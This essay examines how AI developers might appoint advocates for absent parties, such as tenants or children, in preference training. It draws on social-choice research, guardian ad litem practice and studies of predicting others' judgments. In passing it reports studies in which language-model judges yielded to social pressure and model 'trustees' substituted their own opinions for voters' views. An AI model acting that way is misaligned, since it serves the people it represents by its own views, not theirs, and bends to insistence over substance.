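Under the weighted sum, the false report cuts the required weight by more than a third. It has little effect under pooling, because an advocate who already chooses B more than 99 times in 100 can't choose it much more often. But pooling also prevents an advocate whose party really does lose 10 from conveying the size of that loss. A rule that responds to true reports of large losses will also respond to false ones, unless somebody can check them.

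Pooling gives less protection when the absent party has little at stake. If the tenant lost only half a unit, an honest advocate would still choose A 38 per cent of the time, and advocates would need to make 76 per cent of the comparisons to reverse the result. If they chose B every time, they would need 43 per cent. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when raters choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, a rater always gains something by overstating her preferences. The incentive disappears only in the limiting case where everyone's choices are perfectly consistent, because choices then depend only on which option a rater prefers and not on how strongly she prefers it.

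*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers. Ordinary raters may never think about this, but a good advocate would make a point of learning it.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that under an existing method for learning from diverse raters, a single strategic rater can in the worst case destroy almost all the welfare the model might have produced. In the paper's example, she does this by overstating a preference about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody, including her.

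A method is strategy-proof if no participant can do better by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategy-proof method sometimes achieves at most 1/k of the best total welfare. As a compromise, they estimate each rater's preferences separately and take a median, with an allowance for uncertainty. Under certain conditions, this method is nearly strategy-proof, and it approaches the best result as the number of raters and the amount of data increase.

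However, a median works badly for absent parties. With nineteen users and one advocate, the median report on the two letters is a user's, and the advocate's report has almost no effect on it. A party with few advocates therefore has little influence on the median, even if it has a great deal to lose.

Developers might instead pay advocates for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions older payment schemes that can draw out truthful opinions when nobody can observe the right answer. Some of these schemes compare people's reports with one another. A developer could hire several tenants' advocates separately and pay them this way. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Advocates who share a cause might also all exaggerate in the same direction.

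### What an advocate's ratings do to other people

Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a way to calculate who gains and who loses from a model as a whole. They describe each answer by a list of features, such as how firm a letter is or whether it gives a date. For every request, they take the difference in features between two possible answers, α, and multiply it by how far the model's probability p of choosing the first answer exceeds one half. The average over all requests is the model's *impact vector*:

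ψ = average of α × (p − ½)

A person's welfare is then the sum, over all features, of the model's impact on each feature multiplied by how much that person cares about it. A model that tosses a coin has no impact, so everyone's welfare under it is zero.

With only the two letters, a model trained on users alone picks A with probability 0.88, which is 0.38 above one half. The user's welfare is 2 × 0.38 = 0.76, and the tenant's is −5 × 0.38 = −1.90.

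The impact vector describes the whole model. To isolate one participant's effect, the researchers compare everyone's welfare under a model trained with that person's data and under one trained without it. They call the difference a participation externality. If the advocates with 5 per cent of the comparisons count as a single participant, their data lower the user's welfare by about 0.09 and raise the tenant's by about 0.22. These figures would help a developer decide whether the advocates were worth including.

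In real data the figure can be very unreliable. The researchers split each participant's choices into two random halves and calculated the effects from each half. The two sets of results correlated at 0.90 in a study of kidney allocation, but at only 0.39 for ratings of chatbot answers and 0.08 for trolley problems. If a company used half of its tenants' advocate's ratings to calculate what she had done for tenants, the other half might give a quite different answer.

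Wojtowicz and colleagues also use the framework to find strategy-proof rules. In one family of rules, participants vote on each request, and an extra vote for an answer can never make it less likely. Participants gain nothing by exaggerating, because a vote records which answer they prefer but not how strongly. The simplest of these rules is a "random dictatorship", which picks one participant at random for each request and answers as that person would like. If advocates held 5 per cent of the places, they would get letter B one time in twenty. A developer doesn't have to run the lottery, since a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery would, or come as close as the developer likes.

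The researchers calculated what this rule would cost in four sets of human choices, compared with the model that has the highest total welfare.

| What participants chose between | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 52 points |
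| Victims in trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

The rule causes greater losses where opinion is more divided, and in theory the loss has no upper limit. The worst case arises when a small group feels very strongly about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. The researchers say this pattern is generally missing from these datasets. Advocates would introduce it, because they are usually appointed when a party has few advocates and a lot to lose. The losses would then probably be larger than those in the table.

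The kidney data also leave out the people affected, because the respondents chose between patients who did not take part. "Welfare" in that row therefore measures how well an allocation suits the respondents' opinions, and it would not fall if a patient died waiting.

### A limit on harm

Under all the rules so far, a large enough gain for users can outweigh any loss to the tenant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that most current methods improve an average and that safety-critical uses may need stronger guarantees. A developer could set a minimum level for the tenant's welfare. Training would then use the advocate's estimate of how outputs affect the tenant to find the best model for everyone among those that meet the minimum.

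Wojtowicz and colleagues call this harm-bounded alignment:

maximise w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ, subject to Uᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every person i

Here Uᵢ is a person's welfare under the model and bᵢ is that person's floor. The solution is provably the same as an ordinary weighted sum with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below their floor.

In the example, if the tenant has 5 per cent of the weight, the model with the highest total always picks A and leaves her at −2.5. A floor of −1 allows A at most 70 per cent of the time. The method raises the tenant's weight to 29 per cent, where the letters tie, so the developer doesn't have to work out that number in advance. The developer still has to choose a floor, and who should make such choices is a separate question. If both the tenant and the user had a floor of zero, the model would have to pick each letter half the time.

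An advocate can exaggerate here too. If she reported a loss of 10, the limit on A would fall from 70 to 60 per cent. One floor the researchers consider is harder to manipulate, because it lets each person lose at most a fixed fraction of their best available outcome. Doubling every reported loss then also doubles the permitted loss, so the limit stays the same. She could still gain by exaggerating about only some letters.

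In tests on the chatbot ratings, a floor kept anyone from falling below a set level of welfare, but average welfare dropped further as the floor rose. A small number of people accounted for almost all of that drop, and removing one of them from the data would have made everyone else better off. An advocate for a party in that position would lower average welfare more than any other participant, which gives the company a motive to get rid of her.

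Such a floor also applies to the average over all requests, so the model could meet it by treating tenants generously in a thousand letters about parking and harshly in the eviction notices.

These guarantees assume that people report their own true preferences, but an advocate can only estimate the preferences of the people she represents. A strategy-proof rule removes her reason to misstate what she wants for tenants, but she may still want the wrong thing for them. A floor protects a tenant's welfare only as the advocate understands it. The result that a model reproduces its raters' choices is less affected by this problem, because it depends only on how often the raters chose each answer, not on their reasons.

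In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used simulated third parties to train models with a simpler kind of limit. They gave a language model requests for advice about conflicts with other people. For each request, the model listed the people with an interest in the matter and kept the three most relevant. When a researcher asked whether an AI could write his conference reviews, for example, it chose the papers' authors, the senior reviewer in charge and the researcher's partner.

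The model drafted ten answers to each request. A frozen copy of it then judged whether each of the three people and the user would accept each answer. Training taught the model to prefer answers that all four would accept over answers that any of them would veto. Vetoes don't vary in strength, so nobody can exaggerate one, although an advocate could use vetoes too often.

When users announced plans to do something harmful, the model endorsed the plan in 3.4 per cent of the answers that took a clear stand after training, down from 34.4 per cent before. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the top-rated reply had blamed the poster, the model took the poster's side 34.1 per cent of the time, down from 75.0 per cent. But it also blamed more of the posters whom the forum had cleared. Some of the trained models answered as if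 they were the injured party and described their own hurt feelings, until a further round of training corrected this.

The vetoes were crude because the simulated people reacted only to whether an answer endorsed the user or pushed back. A simulated tenant could not have objected to one misleading sentence. The training also makes vetoed answers rarer without ruling them out, so "limit" is too strong a word. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that a model's idea of other people may reflect stereotypes. An advocate could help by checking a sample of the vetoes attributed to tenants.

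### Arguments put to ordinary raters

The advocate could also leave the choice to ordinary raters and give them reasons. Raters would read a short statement beside the two letters, for instance that a family with a damp bedroom needs a date so that it can decide whether to move the child out. They would then make an ordinary comparison after thinking about the tenant.

Persuading the raters could have more effect than voting. Suppose the raters had considered only the user, and the statement persuades them to count one tenth of the tenant's loss. The gap between the letters falls from 2 to 1.5, and they choose A with probability 0.82. That is a slightly bigger change than the advocates achieved with 5 per cent of the comparisons. If the raters counted two fifths of the loss, they would split evenly between the two letters.

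The evidence that raters would respond to an advocate's argument is indirect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and 91 per cent of the swaps went unnoticed. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often have no settled preference and make one up from cues in the question. Such raters would probably respond to an argument, but they might respond just as much to its tone or its place on the screen. Neither study tested advocates' arguments. A developer could test their effect by giving some raters the tenant's case, some the landlord's and some both.

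Raters are increasingly AI models themselves, which gives more reason to worry. Wu tested fifteen language models as judges and found that nearly all complied under explicit social pressure. Such a judge might side with the tenant because the advocate was insistent, and it would presumably side with an insistent landlords' association too.

### Drafting and auditing written principles

An advocate who helps write the developer's principles contributes sentences, such as "Tell tenants how much notice the law gives them," and doesn't need to rate anything. Conitzer and colleagues describe how constitutional AI, the method behind Anthropic's constitution, uses such sentences in training. The model drafts an answer, then several times draws a principle from the list and revises the answer to fit it. Separately, a model reads some of the principles and chooses between two answers to the same request.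 The developer trains the reward model on the probability of each choice.

The model uses written principles to make a very large number of judgments that nobody has to make by hand, so one sentence from an advocate can affect every letter about a tenancy. But her influence is limited. If the model draws one principle at random from a list of twenty each time, hers comes up in 5 per cent of draws. Another principle may tell the model to serve the user, and the model's output then depends on which one it gives priority. Only wording such as "where possible" or "never" can express how much is at stake, and a drafter can exaggerate with those words as easily as with a number.

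Vague principles fail in a different way. A model required to be "considerate" to tenants can meet that requirement with a polite opening and still leave out the repair. The advocate will discover this only if she reads what the model writes after training, so drafting principles is much less useful if she doesn't also audit the results.

An advocate shouldn't rely on the company's own measurements to tell whether her judgment has changed the model. In one of Wu's experiments, when half of the preference data were corrupt, choosing answers by the reward model's score worked no better than choosing at random. The scores kept rising anyway, so anyone watching them would have thought that training was going well. But a housing lawyer who read fifty of the assistant's letters would notice that none of them gave a date for the repair.

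## Should an advocate argue for wishes or for interests?

An advocate who audits an assistant's letters needs to know what makes a letter bad. Many tenants would welcome a letter that offers them £2,000 to move out by the end of the month, but the housing lawyer knows what a new deposit and a removal van cost. If the developer asks her how much the letter is worth to the tenant, she could honestly give a positive number based on what tenants want or a negative one based on what she thinks is good for them.

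American courts have faced the same choice for decades, mostly in cases about children whose parents may have abused or neglected them.

### How a guardian ad litem works

A court appoints a guardian ad litem (Latin for "for the suit") to represent a child or an incapacitated adult in one case. Under federal law, every state is expected to provide one when an abuse or neglect case goes to court, according to *Literature Review of Studies on the Effectiveness of Advocacy Models for Children* (2021), a report by OPPAGA, the Florida legislature's research office.

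A case typically begins when a child welfare agency asks a judge for custody of a child. The judge appoints the guardian, who may be a lawyer, a paid professional or a trained volunteer. Most volunteers belong to local programmes of Court Appointed Special Advocates (CASA), which started in Seattle in 1977. In some places the volunteer is the guardian. More often, she advises the court alongside a lawyer who holds that title (Lawson and Berrick, 2013, *Establishing CASA as an Evidence-Based Practice*).

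Volunteers then investigate the case. *Ohio CASA Evaluation* (Crane, Bailey and colleagues, 2023) describes how they interview relatives and teachers, read the court documents and look for services the child needs. A volunteer usually has only one child, while social workers and lawyers have many. Volunteers also tend to stay on the case. In one large sample cited by Lawson and Berrick, 68 per cent of children had the same volunteer throughout their case, but only 10 per cent had the same social worker.

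The volunteer then reports to the judge and recommends where the child should live and what help the family should get. The judge can ignore these recommendations, though most of the judges in a survey of more than 500 used such recommendations in their decisions. Afterwards the volunteer checks that the agency does what the judge ordered. The court normally discharges the volunteer when the case closes, for example because the child has gone home or been adopted.

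The procedure for adults is similar. If a son asks a court to let him manage the affairs of his mother, who has dementia, the judge may send a guardian ad litem to visit her, find out what she wants and report on whether she needs somebody to decide for her.

An AI developer could copy most of this. Ordinary raters see two letters and know nothing about the flat, whereas a guardian would visit it and look at the damp. But because developers keep retraining their models, while court cases end, a developer would have to decide when an advocate's job was over.

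### Best interests, instructions and substituted judgment

A guardian ad litem argues for a child's best interests, which may differ from what the child wants. A client-directed lawyer argues for what the child says she wants, as a lawyer would for an adult.

If a child welfare agency removes a twelve-year-old girl from a mother who drinks, and the girl wants to go home, a guardian might tell the judge that she would be safer with her aunt. A client-directed lawyer would argue for sending her home, and might propose daily visits from a relative to reassure the judge.

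Substituted judgment is a third standard, for people who can't instruct a lawyer. The advocate chooses what the client would probably have chosen. This works best for someone who once had opinions. A man who spent fifty years refusing to go into hospital has left plenty of evidence about what he would say now. OPPAGA also mentions using the standard for infants, but a baby has left no such evidence, so an advocate who asks what the baby would have chosen will probably choose whatever she thinks is best for it.

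Specialists in children's law have mostly favored arguing for the child's wishes. OPPAGA reports that national experts have recommended a client-directed lawyer for every child in these cases since at least 1995. The American Bar Association agrees, and supports best-interests advocates in addition to the lawyer but not as a replacement.

One reason to argue for wishes is distrust of the people who decide what is best. *However Kindly Intentioned* (2016), a law review article, objects that appointing a volunteer advocate takes the power to speak for a child away from the parents without giving it to the child. The volunteer bases what she presents as the child's position on her own opinion, and she often comes from a different background. *#CASAsoWhite* (2019), a blog post by NCCPR, a group that campaigns against removing children from their families unnecessarily, cites figures from Court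 Appointed Special Advocates (CASA) itself showing that 84 per cent of volunteers were white, compared with 44 per cent of foster children.

This objection also has a legal version. It takes expertise to say that going home would be bad for a girl, but not to report that she wants to go. *Procedural Due Process and the Improper Expert Opinions of Court-Appointed Special Advocates* argues that juvenile courts should hold volunteers' opinions to the rules for expert testimony and therefore exclude them.

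The case for best interests is that children sometimes ask for things that will hurt them. The girl may want to go home because she is loyal to her mother, or because her mother told her to say so. Somebody should be able to tell the judge that, which a lawyer who takes her instructions can hardly do.

Young people who have been through the child welfare system seem to want advocates to argue for both their wishes and their interests. Crane and colleagues held focus groups with 21 college students who had been in foster care. The students wished they had had much more say in court and in where they lived, but they also wanted adults who would believe their reports of abuse and act on them. In the Washington State Center for Court Research's *Evaluation of the Washington State Dependent Child Legal Representation Program* (2021), a young man recalls that his lawyer was there "to protect me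 and express my opinion". In hard cases, protecting a child conflicts with expressing the child's opinion.

### Do children with advocates do better?

To compare the standards fairly, a court would have to assign children at random either to a best-interests guardian or to a lawyer who follows their instructions. OPPAGA reviewed 37 studies of advocates for children and found that only two assigned children at random, and neither made this comparison. One compared 60 children in California who had a volunteer with 62 who didn't. The other gave 409 children in Michigan either a lawyer or a lawyer working with a social worker.

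Most of the remaining studies compare children who had an advocate with children who didn't, but the two groups also differ in other ways. *Who Gets a CASA?* (Osborne, Lawson and Manrique-Betanzos, 2018) examined the records of 31,371 children who entered care in Texas over two years. About 56 per cent got a volunteer advocate. The odds were twice as high for children with three or more siblings, about 50 per cent higher for teenagers, and also higher for children who had suffered several kinds of maltreatment. Judges were giving volunteers the harder cases, so a simple comparison would make the volunteers appear responsible for problems the children already had.

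Osborne and other researchers then tried to correct for this in the largest study of CASA so far, *The effect of CASA on child welfare permanency outcomes*. They used the records to estimate each child's chance of getting a volunteer, then gave more weight to children who got one despite a low chance or didn't despite a high one. For example, if four in five children with a certain history get a volunteer, a child with that history who doesn't get one counts five times, because she also represents the four who do. After this correction, those of the 31,754 children who had a volunteer were still less likely to reach a permanent home.

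The difference was small. Kathleen LaValle, who runs the CASA programme in Dallas, quotes these percentages from the study:

| How the case ended | With a volunteer | Without a volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Child returned to parents | 29.1% | 31.6% |
| Adoption | 31.1% | 28.4% |
| Guardianship by a relative | 30.5% | 31.8% |
| No permanent home | 9.3% | 8.2% |

NCCPR reported that children with a volunteer were 20 per cent less likely to find a permanent home. That figure is almost certainly a fall in the odds, which means a much smaller fall in probability when nearly all children find a home. If the probability had fallen by 20 per cent, only about 73 per cent of children with a volunteer would have found a home, but 91 per cent did.

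LaValle complains that the study counted children whose cases were still open as having no permanent home, and that it didn't record what the volunteers had recommended. The researchers also conceded that the two groups probably still differed in ways the records didn't show. LaValle has an obvious interest in the matter, but these are reasonable points. However, NCCPR notes that the CASA organisation in Texas commissioned and paid for the research, so it's hard to accuse the researchers of setting out to embarrass the organisation.

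Part of this disagreement is about what is good for children. NCCPR thinks returning to parents is usually the best result and adoption by strangers the worst permanent one. LaValle thinks adoption by a relative is better than guardianship by the same relative, and complains that the study didn't separate adoptions by relatives from other adoptions. Anyone who judges best-interests advocates by their results must first decide what the children's interests are, which is the same question the advocates have to answer.

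The Ohio results show that selection can also make advocates look more effective than they are. Crane and colleagues compared 374 children who had a volunteer with 82 in the same two counties who didn't. Those with a volunteer had ten times the odds of reaching a permanent home. This surprisingly large difference is probably due largely to how volunteers got their cases. The researchers chose these counties because assignment depended mainly on which volunteers were available. But 342 of the 374 children came from Lucas County, where volunteers picked the cases they wanted and lawyers took those left after three rounds. Much of the comparison group may therefore have been children whom every volunteer had passed over.

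The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared counties with CASA programmes to counties without them. In the one big-city county they examined this way, white children with a volunteer had about a third of the odds of going home to their families, and children of colour had half the odds of reaching a permanent home. Counties also differ in their courts and services, so these figures aren't conclusive either.

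An AI developer could avoid most of this trouble by randomly choosing the requests on which an advocate gives her opinion, training one model with those opinions and another without, and comparing the letters.

### Two studies of children's lawyers

In the best experiment on children's representatives, *Evaluation of the QIC-ChildRep Best Practices Model Training for Attorneys Representing Children*, Orlebeke, Zhou and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 264 lawyers in Georgia and Washington State to two groups. One group received two days of training in skills such as understanding the child's world and assessing her safety, followed by about two and a half years of group meetings and individual coaching. The other group carried on as before. Court staff appointed lawyers from a list that alternated between the two groups, and together the lawyers represented 4,274 children.

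On average, children with trained lawyers were no more likely to reach a permanent home. In Washington, however, those who had a lawyer within six months were 40 per cent more likely to reach a permanent home in that time. There was no such difference in Georgia. The Washington result is promising but not conclusive, because it was one result among several subgroups and about half of the children in the study had not yet reached a permanent home when it ended.

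Lawyers in Washington followed their clients' instructions, while those in Georgia combined this with best-interests work. Orlebeke and colleagues suggest that training built around the child's voice may feel less natural to a lawyer who has to make her own recommendation. But the Washington lawyers had also volunteered for the study, whereas judges had enrolled the Georgia lawyers. The Washington lawyers attended a median of seven out of ten group meetings, compared with three out of seven in Georgia. Any of these factors could explain the difference between the states. Within each state, trained and untrained lawyers worked to the same standards, so the experiment tested the training rather than the choice between wishes and interests.

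Washington later tried giving every child in two counties a trained lawyer who argued for the child's stated interests. Using records of 1,451 children, the Washington State Center for Court Research compared the change in those counties with the change over the same period in two counties that continued as usual. Children in the pilot were about 45 per cent more likely to return to their parents. They moved between foster placements 30 per cent less often, and unplanned changes of school fell by 65 per cent.

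These results are encouraging for lawyers, but they are weaker evidence about wishes than they seem. The median age of the children was 3.8, so many of them couldn't have told a lawyer much. The researchers also compared the lawyers with usual practice, in which many children had no lawyer at all. They tried to ask young people whether they had felt heard, but after a great deal of effort they obtained only one usable interview.

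### Burke, Pitkin and Mansbridge

Political theorists have the same argument about members of parliament, who may act as trustees, using their own judgment, or as delegates, following their voters' wishes. In 1774 Edmund Burke, the new member for Bristol, told his voters that a representative owes them his judgment as well as his hard work, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Burke later supported freer trade with Ireland, which many Bristol merchants opposed, and in 1780 he withdrew from the election when it was clear he would lose.

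The voters of Bristol could get rid of a trustee they disliked, but a toddler can't, so Burke's position is riskier for absent parties. Burke thought people without a vote could have "virtual" representation if a member elected by others shared their interests and feelings. But he warned in 1792 that this wouldn't last unless some people of the same kind had real representation. That is good advice for tenants, and it means putting a few of them on the panel with the lawyer.

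Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), argued that neither side can be completely right, because someone who only passes on messages isn't really acting for anybody, and someone who constantly defies the people she represents isn't representing them. Pitkin concluded that a representative should act in people's interests and remain responsive to them. She may go against their wishes, but then owes them a good explanation in terms of their own interests. So the housing lawyer may mark down the £2,000 letter if she can show tenants the cost of moving, but not merely because she thinks she knows better.

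Jane Mansbridge's *Rethinking Representation* (2003) complicates the choice between wishes and interests. Voters often choose representatives who already think as they do, then leave them alone. Mansbridge calls these representatives "gyroscopic" because they steer by their own convictions. They often do what their voters would have wanted without being told. She also describes "surrogate" representatives, who speak for people outside their districts, such as Barney Frank, a gay congressman from Massachusetts to whom gay people across the United States looked for representation.

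A former tenant could probably speak for tenants in this way, and someone who cares deeply about animals might do it for a cat. But in Mansbridge's account, voters choose the person with the right convictions. Someone else has to choose for absent parties, and may prefer an advocate whose convictions are convenient.

### When the trustee is a language model

A trustee's own opinions can slip into her idea of what is good for other people. *From Delegates to Trustees* measured this in four language models. The researchers had a model invent 100 American voters. As a delegate, each model predicted how a voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how much a yes or a no would benefit that voter in the short and long run, and the researchers derived a vote from the estimates. They also asked each model for its own view.

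On disputed policies such as immigration and the minimum wage, the models voted more in line with their own opinions as trustees than as delegates. GPT-4o's votes matched its own opinion 63 per cent of the time when it acted as a delegate, and 83 per cent when it acted as a trustee giving most weight to the long run. The change was largest for Republican voters. Averaged over the models, the share of votes cast for them that matched the model's opinion rose from 19 per cent with a delegate to nearly 62 per cent with a trustee. For Democrats it fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent.

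The trustees also moved towards expert opinion on questions where experts agree, such as cutting carbon emissions. The researchers count this as a benefit of trusteeship. But the models' own views already matched the experts' on all of those questions, so a trustee that followed only its own views would have produced much the same result.

The voters were fictional, so nobody can check whether the trustees served them well. Still, the pattern resembles the complaint about white volunteers and black families. People whose views differ most from the trustee's have the most to lose from her judgment, and her mistakes about them are the hardest for her to notice.

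### Which standard suits which absent party?

Tenants can say what they want, so their advocate should start by arguing for that. The lawyer knows things they don't, but she can tell them. If they still prefer the £2,000 after seeing the costs, she should report that and add her own doubts separately. She could ask a few of the people looking for a flat and assume the rest want roughly the same.

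A ten-year-old knows whether she wants to change schools, but she may not know what mould does to her lungs. The American Bar Association's arrangement would suit her. One advocate would argue to the developer for what she wants, and another for what is good for her.

For the grandmother with dementia, substituted judgment is the natural standard, because she had decades to form and express opinions. But relatives often guess those opinions wrong, and her earlier wishes may conflict with her present ones. Suppose she always said she would never leave her flat, and now she cries every night because the flat is cold. An advocate who follows only the earlier wish ignores the distress she is clearly expressing now.

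The two-year-old has wishes too, but they are mostly about the next few minutes, so the advocate has to argue from the child's interests about whether to repair the damp by March. Those interests are fairly uncontroversial, since everyone agrees that mould is bad for toddlers.

When a cat leaves a cold room for a warm one, its advocate can report the choice much as a delegate would. But the cat will fight to stay out of the carrier that takes it to the vet. Its behaviour is a poor guide to its interests when effects are delayed, so the advocate has to judge for herself.

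An advocate for the people of 2090 can safely assume that they will want a dry building, clean air and enough money to live on, but she can't say whether they will want open-plan kitchens. The more specific her claims, the more likely she is to be describing her own tastes, as the language models did.

### Can a preference utilitarian accept an advocate for interests?

Preference utilitarians count satisfied preferences, but there is a good argument that an advocate who sets wishes aside can still suit them. John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up people's utilities, thought that only people's "true" preferences should count, meaning those they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. If tenants take the £2,000 because they don't know how much moving costs, their true preference is to stay. If "interests" means true preferences, an advocate for interests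 is estimating what preference utilitarians want to count. For the toddler and the people of 2090, she forecasts what they will want later. A similar proposal in AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "extrapolated volition", would align a system with what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think.

The argument against this is that it gives the advocate too much discretion. She can describe any opinion of hers as what the tenants would want if they were wiser, and there are no wiser tenants to contradict her. Existing wishes also matter in themselves. The girl who has to live with her aunt goes to bed every night wanting to be at home. Her safety may justify keeping her there, but a preference utilitarian has to count her unmet wish, and a guardian who reports only on her best interests may leave it out.

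The two views conflict directly when something is supposed to be good for people who will never want it. Suppose that by 2090 children grow up without ever playing outdoors and don't miss it. A best-interests advocate could say that they have lost something important. A preference utilitarian could agree only if the children would want to play outdoors once they had tried it, or if the loss frustrated another of their wishes, such as the wish to be healthy.

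So a preference utilitarian can accept an advocate for interests if she says whose preferences she is predicting and under what conditions. The developer could ask the lawyer for two ratings. She might report that tenants rate the £2,000 letter at plus 1 when they first read it and at minus 2 once they know the cost of moving. That gap would be a reason to mention the cost in the letter.

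## How accurately can people judge on behalf of others?

Both of the housing lawyer's ratings of the £2,000 letter are predictions. A developer could check her prediction of tenants' first reaction by showing the letter to some of them. Researchers have run similar checks on paid raters, couples and patients' relatives. Most people do better than chance when they judge for someone else, though often not by much, and they tend to overrate their ability.

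### Predicting what another group finds offensive

*Vicarious annotation* means asking a rater to predict how members of another group would judge an item. For a letter sent to tenants, the rater might give a single verdict ("tenants would find this threatening") or estimate the share of tenants who would object ("70 per cent would find this threatening"). Researchers can then measure the error by asking enough tenants, since each tenant's rating gives only her own opinion.

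Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) ran the first test of this kind in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*. They used 2,310 comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, including 600 that contained the word "abortion" and 600 that contained "gun". About twenty Americans, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents, judged each comment. Each rater said how offensive they found the comment and how offensive they thought people of the other two affiliations would find it.

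The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would produce.

| Whose opinion | Who predicted it | General comments | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
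| Republicans | Independents | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.38 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.46 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The predictions were mediocre for general comments and mostly useless for abortion and guns. Independents predicted Republicans better than Democrats did on abortion, but slightly worse on general comments. The results for guns may partly reflect noise. The three groups' own opinions on guns also hardly agreed with one another, and six or seven raters are too few to show reliably what all Republicans think.

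On general comments, trying to predict another group's view instead of giving one's own opinion also made surprisingly little difference, changing κ by at most 0.04 in all six pairings. For example, Independents' κ with Republicans was 0.39 when they gave their own opinion and 0.35 when they tried to predict Republicans' views. The difference was larger on abortion, where their own opinions scored 0.36 and their predictions 0.15.

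The outsiders sometimes agreed with each other and were still wrong. Republicans and Independents largely agreed about which abortion comments would offend Democrats (κ = 0.57), but neither group predicted what offended Democrats any better than chance. So if an AI developer hires three tenants' advocates and they all agree, their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

### Many advocates or a few tenants?

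A single verdict for a whole group hides disagreement within it. In *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people to estimate what share of a group would hold a given view. First, about fifty women and fifty men said whether each of 120 online comments, half aimed at women and half at men, was toxic. Another 258 people then estimated what percentage of women or men would call a comment toxic.

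These estimates varied less than individual yes-or-no answers, but they were biased, too low for toxic comments and too high for harmless ones. When every answer cost the same, asking the group directly was more accurate at every budget the researchers tried. Outsiders' estimates were more accurate only when members of the group were expensive to reach and the budget was small. For example, if a woman's own answer cost ten times as much as a man's guess about women, and the budget covered only one woman's answer, buying several guesses was more accurate.

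Outsiders were less biased when they estimated the views of both sexes at once, perhaps because this made them think about how the two differ. On a limited budget, the most accurate method was to collect many cheap guesses and correct them with one to three direct answers. A developer could do the same by having the lawyer rate a thousand letters and showing a few of them to tenants.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, explain why adding more outsiders soon stops helping. If k people predict f and a developer averages their predictions, the expected squared error is

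bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here V measures how much individual predictions scatter, and γ is the correlation between different people's errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. Advocates who read the same newspapers and went to the same law schools will have a high γ, and hiring more of them won't fix the mistakes they share.

Suppose that 70 per cent of tenants would find a letter threatening. Advocates guess 10 points too low on average, their guesses have a standard deviation of 20 points, and γ is 0.3. The typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is then as follows:

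| Number of people asked | Advocates estimating the share | Tenants answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 points | 46 points |
| 4 | 17 points | 23 points |
| 10 | 16 points | 14 points |
| 100 | 15 points | 5 points |

With these invented but fairly ordinary numbers, one advocate is slightly more accurate than four tenants, but ten tenants are more accurate than any number of advocates. An advocate is therefore a reasonable choice only if the developer can't find ten tenants.

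Language models can also make such estimates. Amin and colleagues found that, on the same 120 comments, one estimate from a good model was about as accurate as the answers of three to five women. The main models they tested were also more accurate than a single human predictor, whether the target group was women, men or non-binary people. Human predictors were less accurate when judging for another gender, especially when women predicted men, while the models' accuracy varied less between groups.

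On a separate set of chatbot conversations, the models' errors grew as the target group became more specific, and they were generally larger for racial minorities. Human predictors also beat most models at identifying the comments on which men and non-binary people differed. A model might therefore predict the views of tenants in general quite well but those of elderly Somali tenants in Leeds poorly. Toxicity is also a narrow test, and Amin and colleagues warn against assuming that the results hold for moral or political questions.

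Some of the models became less accurate when they reasoned before answering. Their reasoning drifted from estimating how many people would call a comment toxic to deciding whether it met a definition of toxicity. A lawyer asked whether tenants would find a letter threatening could easily do the same, and work out whether it breaks the law instead.

### Reading one person's feelings

Predicting an individual's answer is harder than predicting an average, where errors can cancel out. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who marked which of 27 emotions, or "neutral", each of their own posts expressed. For each post, the researchers recruited three raters who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three who differed on at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts.

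| Who labelled the posts | Share of their labels that were right | Share of the author's emotions they found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who shared the author's background | 38% | 29% | 0.32 |
| Raters with a different background | 36% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Language models | 38% | 50% | 0.40 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect rater would score 1. All the figures are averages over the emotions. Everyone did badly, and a shared background helped only a little. The models dated from 2024, so current ones may do better.

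Raters did well when the author named the feeling, with words like "happy" or "thank you", and badly when the feeling was implicit. One author introduced a pet dove called Toki with a smiley and marked the post as love, excitement and optimism, a combination a stranger could hardly have guessed. Some errors may also have come from authors mislabelling their own posts. Some authors marked plainly emotional posts as neutral, though nobody else can tell whether they were wrong.

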